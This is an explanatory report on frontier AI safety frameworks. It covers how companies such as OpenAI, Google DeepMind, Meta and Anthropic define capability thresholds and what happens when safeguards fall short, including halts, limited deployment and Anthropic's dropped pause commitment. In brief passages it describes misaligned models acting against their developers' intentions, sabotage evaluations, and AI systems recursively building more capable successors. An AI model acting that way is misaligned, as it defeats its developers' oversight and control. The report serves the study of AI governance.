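# Graduated and all-or-nothing triggers in frontier AI safety commitments

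## What thresholds, triggers and graduated responses are

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and manage severe risks from its most capable models. In it, the company defines levels of danger in advance and states what it will do when a model reaches them, which may include guarding the model more closely, holding back its release or stopping its development. Companies wrote the first of these policies in 2023, and rules in California and the European Union now build on them. Much of the debate about these policies is over whether a company that cannot make a model safe enough has any option between continuing and stopping.

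Companies that signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 used "frontier" to describe general-purpose AI systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). The term is relative, so a model can fall behind the frontier without changing if more advanced models are released. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write code, answer medical questions and plan holidays, so its developer cannot list all its uses or misuses beforehand.

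### Why companies set thresholds in advance

Some protections take a long time and a lot of money to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger will start on them too late. In *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave this as one reason to set thresholds early. It also warned that without thresholds, companies would make safety decisions ad hoc. They would be making those decisions when they already had a finished model they wanted to sell.

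Frameworks cover only a small part of the harm AI might do. Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a survey of its members' practice, lists the shared areas as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and autonomous behaviour, including AI systems taking over AI research. Harm in these areas could be very large, arrive quickly and be impossible to undo. In its first policy, Anthropic (2023) roughly described the scale as thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

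### If-then commitments from 2023 to 2026

The frameworks rest on if-then commitments, which are promises made in advance that if a model reaches a given threshold, the company will take given measures. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious novice through making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Its developer could offer the model only in ways that reliably kept that help from a determined user, and would have to store the model's weights where terrorists could not get them. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model and remove its refusals. Under this commitment, a developer unable to do both should not release the model or even keep a copy. Karnofsky helped to develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023. He is married to Anthropic's president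 and disclosed the financial interest.

His partner in that work was METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and was then called ARC Evals. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR asked companies to state which capabilities would be too dangerous for their current protections, how they would test for those capabilities, and whether they were prepared to pause if the protections fell behind. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it too early to worry, since both could accept a rule that takes effect only when tests find a dangerous capability. Such a rule depends on reliable tests, and METR conceded that the science behind them was very new. It also suggested that a company whose less careful rivals were racing ahead might continue, provided it openly admitted that its own work was no longer safe.

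Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's text appeared. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for the approach, Anthropic highlighted its commitment to pause scaling models, delay their release, or both, whenever its safety procedures lagged behind. OpenAI published a framework before the end of the year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024.

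The practice spread well beyond these three at the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu, agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and to explain what they would do when a model met them. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. The text requires "explicit processes" for such cases but specifies only this last resort, so each company decides whether to take milder steps first. Governments made a looser promise at the same summit. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work on shared thresholds.

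Four more companies joined the Seoul commitments later. The December 2025 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) counts twelve published frameworks. Some signatories never produced one, including Inflection AI, Mistral AI and Zhipu, according to METR's index of the documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. By then frameworks were also becoming a matter of law. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk. OpenAI (2026) published a second framework in May 2026 to show how its practices fit the law and the code.

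The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, grades AI companies twice a year in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). In July 2026, its reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. By then, what a threshold triggers was no longer a hypothetical question. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's Astra model might meet the highest threshold for cyberattack capability in its framework.

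### Threshold, trigger, safeguards and halt

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk at which a framework or law calls for action. A compute threshold counts the computation used to train a model. It is easy to check but a poor guide to danger, because better methods can produce the same capability with less computation. A risk threshold limits the probability and size of harm, much as aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but AI lacks the failure records that support such figures in aviation. Most companies use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do, such as give clear instructions for making a lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Frontier Model Forum regards these as a workable compromise, with the drawback that they can miss how people will actually use the system.

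A trigger is a threshold together with the response that follows when a model crosses it, though the field uses these terms more loosely. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) noted that some practitioners use "capability threshold" to mean a capability paired with adequate protections, while others mean the capability alone. It used "red line" for a capability that is unacceptable whatever the protections. Separating thresholds from triggers makes it easier to see what response a framework attaches to its thresholds, which is sometimes very little.

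Safeguards are measures that lower the risk from a model, such as misuse filters, monitoring and protection of the weights. A halt is a stop to training, internal use or release. A company can halt release and continue training, so the word "halt" alone doesn't specify which activity stops.

With an all-or-nothing trigger, the activity either continues or stops. A graduated trigger adds at least one defined restriction short of a full stop, such as limited access, a smaller training run or a pause of some workloads.

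### Three things that go by the name "graduated"

People call a framework graduated, or tiered, because it has several danger levels, because its safeguards get stronger from level to level, or because it offers several responses when the safeguards are not good enough. Only the last of these makes a trigger graduated in the sense just given. A framework with many danger levels and safeguards matched to them can still have an all-or-nothing trigger.

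Take an invented company, Alder, which grades its models by how much they would help someone to attack a power grid.

| Danger level | Safeguards required before release | If the safeguards fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Rules of use | No release |
| High | Rules of use, filters, monitoring of accounts | No release |
| Critical | All of these, plus weights secured against foreign intelligence services | No release |

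Alder's testers rate a new model High. Its filters stop 96 of every 100 test attacks, short of the company's standard of 99. Despite its levels and safeguards, Alder can now release the model only to everyone or to nobody. Suppose the last cell of the High row instead allowed security staff at electricity companies to use the model for ninety days while engineers repair the filters. The trigger would then be graduated, even if Alder removed the Low and Critical rows.

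Real frameworks tend to follow the same outline, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as two thresholds in sequence. When a model reaches a capability that could enable extreme harm, the company adds safeguards. The company then judges whether the model, with those safeguards, may go on to further training or release. Adding safeguards is a kind of response, but if they are sufficient, the activity continues in full. All-or-nothing and graduated triggers differ in what happens when the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough.

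Adding more danger levels may only add more all-or-nothing triggers. OpenAI has proposed shared industry rules that would require developers to show at each successive threshold that they have adequate safeguards before proceeding, according to the article *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). As described, the proposal includes no intermediate response at any threshold. California's law likewise mentions "multiple-tiered thresholds", but the phrase refers to levels of danger and doesn't specify how developers should respond to them.

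A safeguard can be hard to tell apart from an intermediate response. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists vetting users and releasing models in stages among ordinary ways to reduce risk. A company could therefore limit a model to vetted users, declare the risk acceptable and pass its own gate, and the result would look just like Alder's ninety days. The difference is whether the company's framework defined the limited release beforehand. If it did, outsiders can check who was supposed to get access and for how long. Otherwise, the company settles those terms under pressure.

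Experts seem to have given more thought to levels than to responses. In autumn 2024, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 specialists to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Respondents tended to oppose a single threshold for unacceptable risk (an average of -0.67 on a scale from -2 to 2), but a quarter had no view either way on whether there should be more than two tiers. The second most divisive statement concerned whether capability thresholds should decide a pause in development. The survey also listed sixteen actions companies might take or avoid once a model exceeds a threshold, from telling the board to pausing development. None was explicitly a partial restriction, such as limited access, so the results don't show whether these experts would want one.

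### How one response can differ from another

Responses differ most obviously in which activity the company restricts: training, internal use or release. METR made this distinction from the start. In its 2023 example, a developer that could not prevent misuse of a model for bioweapons would not let anyone use it, including its own staff, whereas a developer that could not protect the weights would hold off building more models of that kind. METR's later comparison found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight, and these were not all the same companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages. Some frameworks go further than halting development and include deleting the weights.

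Responses also differ in who keeps access. A company can offer a model to the public, to vetted organisations, to its own staff or to a small team in a sealed-off environment. METR's founding text suggested that a model able to copy itself and spread be kept in "extremely secure settings". Under its framework, the South Korean company Naver can open a risky system to authorised users only. These restrictions work only while the company holds the sole copy of the weights, so it cannot restrict access again once it has published them.

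Restrictions also differ in how long they last. A restriction may run until a fixed date, until the company meets a stated condition, or indefinitely, which METR considered appropriate for capabilities that could cause human extinction. If a restriction has no stated end, someone must decide when to lift it, and companies have often been vague about this. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a joint slowdown or pause in frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that the proposals did not specify what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

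Finally, a response may follow automatically or depend on somebody's judgment. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. NVIDIA's framework reserves the riskiest models for approval by an independent committee. This moves the decision to a more senior level as the danger rises but does not determine the outcome. Numerical thresholds do not make a response automatic either. xAI sets its thresholds as scores on public tests, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to decisions about release.

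### Early-warning levels

Some thresholds only trigger more testing, because nobody can test directly for the most concerning capabilities. Karnofsky observes that the ideal experiment would test whether novices given an AI model and some equipment could produce and release a weapon. Evaluators instead set easier tasks, such as biology questions. A model that does badly on these, after a serious effort to draw out its best performance, is probably far from having the dangerous capability. A model that does well may have it, but may also lack the harder skills or have memorised similar questions. A good score is therefore an alert, and the sensible response is a slower and more expensive test. Google DeepMind's framework has "alert thresholds" of this type.

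An alert changes what the testers do but not access to the model, so adding one to an all-or-nothing trigger does not make the trigger graduated. Karnofsky also describes a more cautious design, in which the company leaves a buffer and applies the promised measures as soon as tests suggest that the dangerous capability is near. Several developers took a similar approach in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies applied stronger safeguards as a precaution, announcing that new models had set off early warnings or that the companies could not rule out that further evaluation would show a threshold had been crossed.

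Both designs will produce false alarms, one of the concerns METR listed about the whole approach in 2023. After a false alarm at an alert level, the company spends some time on testing, but a false alarm at a level that restricts the model can keep a harmless product from everyone who would have used it. A company whose only restriction is a halt to release therefore has a strong reason to set that level high.

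## What company frameworks require when a threshold is crossed

The response to a crossed threshold depends on a few sentences in each company's framework, and companies revise those sentences often. OpenAI still uses version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, but by August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and the company is working on a framework to codify this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. Meta replaced its framework the same month, as announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026).

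### From test result to decision at OpenAI

OpenAI tracks three kinds of dangerous capability and sets two thresholds for each. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches Critical if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat.

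| Category | High | Required at High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps a novice with basic training to create a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before external release | Helps an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or engineers a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | As above, plus safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks when given only a broad goal |
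| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Surpasses human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

A misaligned model acts against its developers' intentions. OpenAI treats misalignment separately from misuse because filters that stop a malicious customer may not prevent a model from causing harm by itself.

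OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on a model before releasing it. The company decides beforehand which scores would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff send the results to the company's Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an attempt by experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. It also weighs how reliable the tests were, so a high score alone does not determine its conclusion.

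If the model has crossed a threshold, staff identify the ways the planned release could lead to harm, choose safeguards against each and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. The advisory group then reviews a Safeguards Report. It can judge the safeguards sufficient and recommend release, or ask for more evidence. If it finds them insufficient, it can recommend stronger safeguards or "potential alternative deployment conditions". Its recommendations should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

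The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. The same person appoints the advisory group's members and can act without consulting them. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's duties begin earlier for a Critical model than for a High one. It must keep a High model secure during development, but most of the other safeguards can wait until release. A Critical model needs safeguards during development even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. In all three categories, OpenAI also undertakes to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

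Because the framework requires only that the standard be "specified", OpenAI could end this halt by writing an adequate standard, before building anything that met it. The general duty to minimise risk during development would still apply, so OpenAI could not properly continue without working safeguards. But the framework does not set out what happens if OpenAI has a standard and fails to meet it. The company might halt again, or it might decide that a smaller training run or a closed test was safe enough.

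"Further development" is also open to interpretation. On a narrow reading, OpenAI would stop training the model that reached Critical but could still let its staff use it. On a broad reading, it would also stop work on that model's successors. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it had not replaced version 2 by September 2026, when it designated its Astra model Critical in *Path to Astra*.

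OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. A companion document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, has three tiers for most risks. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the top two tiers largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical. But the companion document covers smaller disasters than the Preparedness Framework does, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures reduce it.

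### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In April 2026, the company added Tracked Capability Levels below some of these. The new levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as AI research and misalignment. Flynn, King and Dragan wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (2025, updated for the framework's new version) that the lower levels should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

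When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company estimates how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans will focus on safeguards, but a plan may include changing the alert threshold itself if the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Changing a threshold that triggers too early is sensible, but outsiders would struggle to distinguish this from a relaxation of the rules unless the company published its reasons.

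Google DeepMind then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and its rules vary with the activity. For misuse risks, it requires adequate deployment safeguards, such as monitoring and safety training, only before external release. For example, if its filters could not stop customers from using a model for serious cyberattacks, the company could not release the model externally with those filters, but it could keep using and developing the model internally if the weights were secure. At the critical levels for AI research, it also requires deployment safeguards before high-risk internal use, but not before further development. OpenAI's rules for High are broadly similar, but Google DeepMind has no counterpart to OpenAI's Critical clause, under which a lack of misuse safeguards can stop development.

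Google DeepMind must protect model weights at every stage of development, so poor security can block further development. Version 3.1 of its framework raised the recommended standard for misuse risks to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, according to the summary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The company can accept a different level of security if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches the protection of similar models. It can also decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

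Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* starts from disasters Meta wants to prevent and works back to what a model would have to contribute to them. It covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and grades risk as critical, high, or moderate or lower. A model now meets the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one of Meta's threat scenarios. In the previous version, it had to "uniquely enable" the scenario, so a model could stay below the threshold if another tool offered the same help.

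The new version of Meta's framework covers more models, but its introduction is less direct about stopping. The earlier version said that if a model reached critical risk and Meta could not mitigate it, "we will stop development". In the matching sentence of the new version, Meta promises to implement the measures it lists for that level. Meta also says it would develop or deploy a model that substantially contributes to a threat scenario once it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards. This implies that Meta would wait until the safeguards are ready, but it is weaker than a promise to stop.

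Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign the risk level from tests on a version of the model without safeguards. After Meta adds safeguards, either of them can ask for more tests, require further safeguards or approve the model.

Meta went ahead with the first models under the new rules. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the model's risks as elevated before safeguards and acceptable after them, for use within the Meta AI assistant. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, a later version with several agents and longer reasoning fell within "moderate or lower risk" in the same setting. The safeguards passed in both cases, so neither case tested what Meta does when safeguards fail.

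### How firm the commitments are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation SaferAI, is the most detailed comparison of these policies. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Four equally weighted groups of criteria cover how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern their decisions. Scores run from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard, and phrases like "we may consider" score lower than firm commitments. Two researchers assigned the initial scores, then two more reviewed them for consistency.

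Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. OpenAI scored 33%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20%, Microsoft and Amazon 18% each, and xAI and NVIDIA 16% each. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%. Many of the low scores may therefore reflect what companies chose to promise more than limits on what they could promise.

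One criterion is whether a company has a policy of pausing development until its safeguards meet the required standard. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI shared the highest score, 50%, and the other eight companies scored 25% or less. OpenAI lost points because its clause does not cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic has since dropped its unilateral pause commitment. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, shared the top score without firmly promising to stop. It wrote only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable".

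METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development. This is a more favourable finding than that of Stelling and colleagues, probably because METR recorded whether such conditions existed, while Stelling and colleagues also judged how clear and binding they were.

A halt clause also depends on a clear test of when safeguards fall short. None of the twelve companies sets a measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). No real framework has an equivalent of the pass mark used by the invented company Alder. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the direction of OpenAI's misuse safeguards but finds it very unclear how much assurance would be enough. Without a pass mark, the executives who judge the safeguards also decide whether crossing the threshold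 has any consequence.

Other companies were precise about different things. Amazon described its security measures over nearly three pages, including named encryption standards, and stated which executives must be told when a model exceeds its threshold. But it did not specify which misuse safeguards apply at each capability level. Microsoft tied security measures to capability levels and gave named senior roles authority over risk. NVIDIA calculated risk from likelihood, severity and observability, and promised regular safety drills. These provisions would help a company notice a problem and report it to the right people, but they do not specify what those people should do next.

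Revisions sometimes made commitments less precise. Between February and August 2025, xAI changed "would" to "may" in many of its commitments. In February, it promised to notify law enforcement immediately in some cases, but by August it said only that it might. Google DeepMind had defined a threshold for AI research partly as a doubling of the pace of progress from 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 of its framework referred instead to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Stelling and colleagues allow that such changes may reflect experience or affect only the public text, but outsiders cannot tell whether they do unless the company explains them.

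The scores measure what companies published, which may differ from what they do, and companies get credit for having a process even if it works badly. For example, a company could earn credit for defining a threshold that is too high to catch a dangerous model. The researchers also had to use judgment, and SaferAI had helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, write its framework. Rankings also change with the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% overall because it looked at much more than the framework. The researchers finished their assessment before Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta revised their frameworks in 2026.

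The criterion's main limitation for assessing intermediate responses is that it measures how firmly a company promised to put development on hold. A company with well-defined milder steps would not necessarily score better.

### Which frameworks are graduated

The table below compares seven frameworks. The entries for xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA rely mainly on Stelling and colleagues and describe versions from before February 2026.

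| Company | Levels | What the levels require | If safeguards fall short | Who decides | Intermediate response named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release, security during development. Critical: safeguards during development too | High: no release on the planned terms. Critical: halt to development until a standard exists | Chief executive or delegate, with advice; board can reverse | In outline: "alternative deployment conditions" |
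| Google DeepMind | Tracked, Critical, with alert thresholds for the latter | Safeguards and security in proportion to risk; a safety case at Critical | Weak misuse safeguards block external release; weak security can also block development | Internal governance function | In part: low-risk release to a few trusted testers |
| Meta | Moderate or lower, high, critical | Measures set by level | More tests or safeguards before approval | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk | Five types of deployment, but no fallback among the options at final approval |
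| xAI | Harm limit of over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Safeguards not matched to levels | May temporarily shut the system down | Unclear | Discretionary steps after an incident |
| Microsoft | Risk levels | Security matched to levels | Halt policy scored 25% or less | Designated senior executives | None noted |
| Amazon | Critical Capability Threshold | Detailed security; other safeguards not matched to levels | Halt policy scored 25% or less | Senior leadership receives the report | None noted |
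| NVIDIA | Risk score | Intervention by risk teams | Halt policy scored 25% or less | Independent committee for the riskiest models | None noted |

The OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta frameworks are all graduated in that they have several danger levels, but a framework can have more levels than responses. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had four levels, from low to critical, which would allow "more tailored mitigations", according to a passage quoted by METR. But Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would not release any model above medium risk, so the four levels led to only two outcomes for release. OpenAI removed the bottom two levels in version 2 because it had not used them in its practical work.

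When safeguards get stronger from level to level, the plans are often least detailed for the most dangerous models. OpenAI described its security controls for its High level in detail but not those for Critical. G42 defined deployment safeguards for its first three levels but not for its fourth. Companies have a reason to wait, since they cannot be sure which protections will suit models that do not yet exist. Google DeepMind states that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a level.

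The remaining sense of "graduated" is a choice of responses when safeguards are inadequate, and the frameworks do little more than outline one. OpenAI comes closest, because its advisory group can recommend alternative deployment conditions when the safeguards do not reduce the risk enough, which is when an intermediate response would be useful. But OpenAI does not define who would get access under those conditions, how long they would have it, or what would end the conditions.

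OpenAI's framework also gives examples of "trust-based access" as possible safeguards for a High model, including identity checks, usage limits and gradual release to wider groups. Because these are only illustrations, they are not a fallback defined in advance.

Google DeepMind does mention a specific kind of limited release in advance. It may skip a full capability assessment for a low-risk external deployment, for example to a few trusted testers, if its governance function finds the remaining risk acceptable. It can do this even when the model has reached a critical level, if it has a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptable. However, the provision is an exception to the testing rules and does not require staff to switch to trusted testers if a wider release fails its review. It also sets no maximum number of testers or time limit.

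Meta distinguishes internal, limited and controlled deployment from closed and open release. In a controlled deployment, a set percentage of users try the model before it becomes widely available. Meta treats this as a stage of product testing rather than an intermediate response to a crossed threshold. If preliminary tests show materially higher risk than earlier assessments did, Meta must add sufficient safeguards before the controlled deployment goes ahead. Its earlier framework required Meta to stop developing a critical-risk model and also to limit access to a small number of experts.

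Some frameworks let companies relax requirements in response to what competitors do. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune noted that OpenAI might consider releasing a model with critical risk under this provision. Google DeepMind also considers the capabilities and safeguards of other publicly available models. Stelling and colleagues warn that such rules could weaken standards across the industry, because each company's reduction lowers the baseline for the rest. The Frontier Model Forum has argued, by contrast, that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

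OpenAI's framework is flexible mostly about deployment. For a model that reaches Critical during training, OpenAI describes no partial measure, such as a smaller training run or a pause of some workloads. Until it has specified a Critical standard, its only stated response is to halt development.

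## The case for and against a binding commitment to pause

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier AI safety framework, which included a promise to pause. It withdrew that promise in February 2026 but kept its existing safeguards and added new reporting duties. The dispute is therefore mostly about what should happen when a future model needs safeguards that the company does not have.

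### From the first policy to the ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, sorted models and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). It described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail. Anthropic later explained that it left the higher levels largely undefined until it better understood what such capable models would involve. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund write that the only exception to the company's promise to pause was an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent.

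Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment but changed its trigger. The first policy had required stronger safeguards for models able to copy themselves and operate on their own. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". When a model reached it, Anthropic would run more evaluations and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer have to apply them automatically. It had concluded that these capabilities, at the level it first considered, did not require ASL-3. That may well have been right, since the original threshold was a stopgap. But a checkpoint is only an alert, so the change removed the automatic consequence without replacing it with a milder one.

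The same revision included something closer to an intermediate response in its rules for trusted users. Under the ASL-3 standard, a model on general release had to withstand intensive red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. For internal use, safety testing and sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic could rely on access controls and monitoring instead. A model that failed the standard for the public might therefore have met the standard for trusted users, in which case Anthropic could have given them access rather than withholding the model from everyone.

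Anthropic also widened the exception in 2024. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insiders, reasoning that people seeking help with weapons were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through stolen weights.

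That same month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. It had not established that its models were dangerous enough to need them, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. The safeguards included tighter security and classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Because the safeguards were ready, Anthropic could keep offering its models. The if-then commitment had worked, at what the company called a reasonable cost, but it was still unknown whether Anthropic would pause if safeguards were not ready.

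### The argument for version 3.0

On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It also said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer included the commitment to pause.

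Holden Karnofsky, who had helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, led the rewrite. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pressing for the change a month later. He objected to the policy's design, and did not believe that existing models already posed a high risk of catastrophe. He argued that Anthropic could not build the next set of safeguards in time without a very long pause, and that the prospect of such a pause distorted the company's assessments. He also expected evidence of danger to remain ambiguous for a long time, and doubted that a company pausing alone would make the world safer.

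### Safeguards out of reach

Anthropic had never fully defined ASL-4, but Karnofsky wrote that people generally took it to include protecting model weights from state-backed hackers, and perhaps also stopping those hackers from jailbreaking the models. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would need this protection within two years. Karnofsky saw only two ways to provide it by then. Anthropic could stop developing models, possibly for years, or it could prioritize security so heavily that the effect would be similar, for instance by deploying models only in very limited settings.

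To show how hard the higher levels were, Anthropic cited Security Level 5, a standard from the research institute RAND for stopping the most capable state attackers. RAND had described this as "currently not possible". But Williams and Freund note that the old policy's ASL-4 security standard corresponded to RAND's Level 4. Level 4 is also very demanding, but RAND's assessment of Level 5 doesn't establish whether Anthropic could have reached Level 4.

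Critics also saw the difficulty as a reason for having the commitment, because the threat of a halt was supposed to make the company prepare early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had not been proactive enough about ASL-4 and would invest even less once it no longer had to stop. Karnofsky replied that people work hardest towards targets that are ambitious but achievable. He said the ASL-3 target had brought many teams together to build defences against jailbreaks, but the goals for ASL-4 were so daunting that staff could only try long shots or make ordinary improvements and hope for more time.

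His account of ASL-3 is good evidence that a public target can focus a company, but weaker evidence that a target works without a penalty, because the pause commitment backed the ASL-3 target.

Karnofsky mentioned limited deployment only as something about as costly as a halt. That may be true for revenue, but a company that deploys a model in limited settings can still study it, serve some customers, and widen access as its safeguards improve. A policy could require limited deployment for a fixed period even if a pause of several years would be unreasonable.

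### Pressure on the people who judge

Under the old policy, a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop. Karnofsky described enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it made one.

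The finding on Claude Opus 4.6 shows why this matters, because Anthropic had to make a difficult judgment while having a strong interest in one answer. That does not show its judgment was wrong, and it published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. But outsiders had little way to tell whether the judgment was sound or just convenient for Anthropic.

One remedy would be to have outsiders make the judgment. Williams and Freund object that under version 3.0, Anthropic still sets its own goals, assesses its own progress and decides what to redact. Karnofsky said that suitable reviewers were scarce, because they would need expertise and access to very sensitive information, without financial or personal ties to a company whose staff have many connections in AI safety. He preferred to gain experience with outside review before making it a general requirement. Williams and Freund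 reply that Anthropic could help such reviewers establish themselves by promising to work with them.

The new policy has not entirely removed the incentive either. Its heaviest duties apply once AI can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and Anthropic decides when that has happened. In July 2026, the company specified that the acceleration test would not be met if AI tools were greatly speeding up research but other factors kept overall progress steady. It explained that it wanted to identify the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. The clarification is consistent with that aim, but it also shows how much the heaviest duties depend on Anthropic's own definition.

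Karnofsky's point about pressure supports a smaller consequence at least as well as it supports no consequence. Staff would find it easier to report that a model might have crossed a threshold if the report led to two months of restricted access instead of two years without a new model.

### The grey zone

Karnofsky used the term "grey zone" for situations in which a company cannot show that a risk is low but also cannot convince others that it is high. Biology is his main example. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the company's quick biological tests, so it could not make a strong argument that they were safe, but the tests did not show that they were dangerous either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

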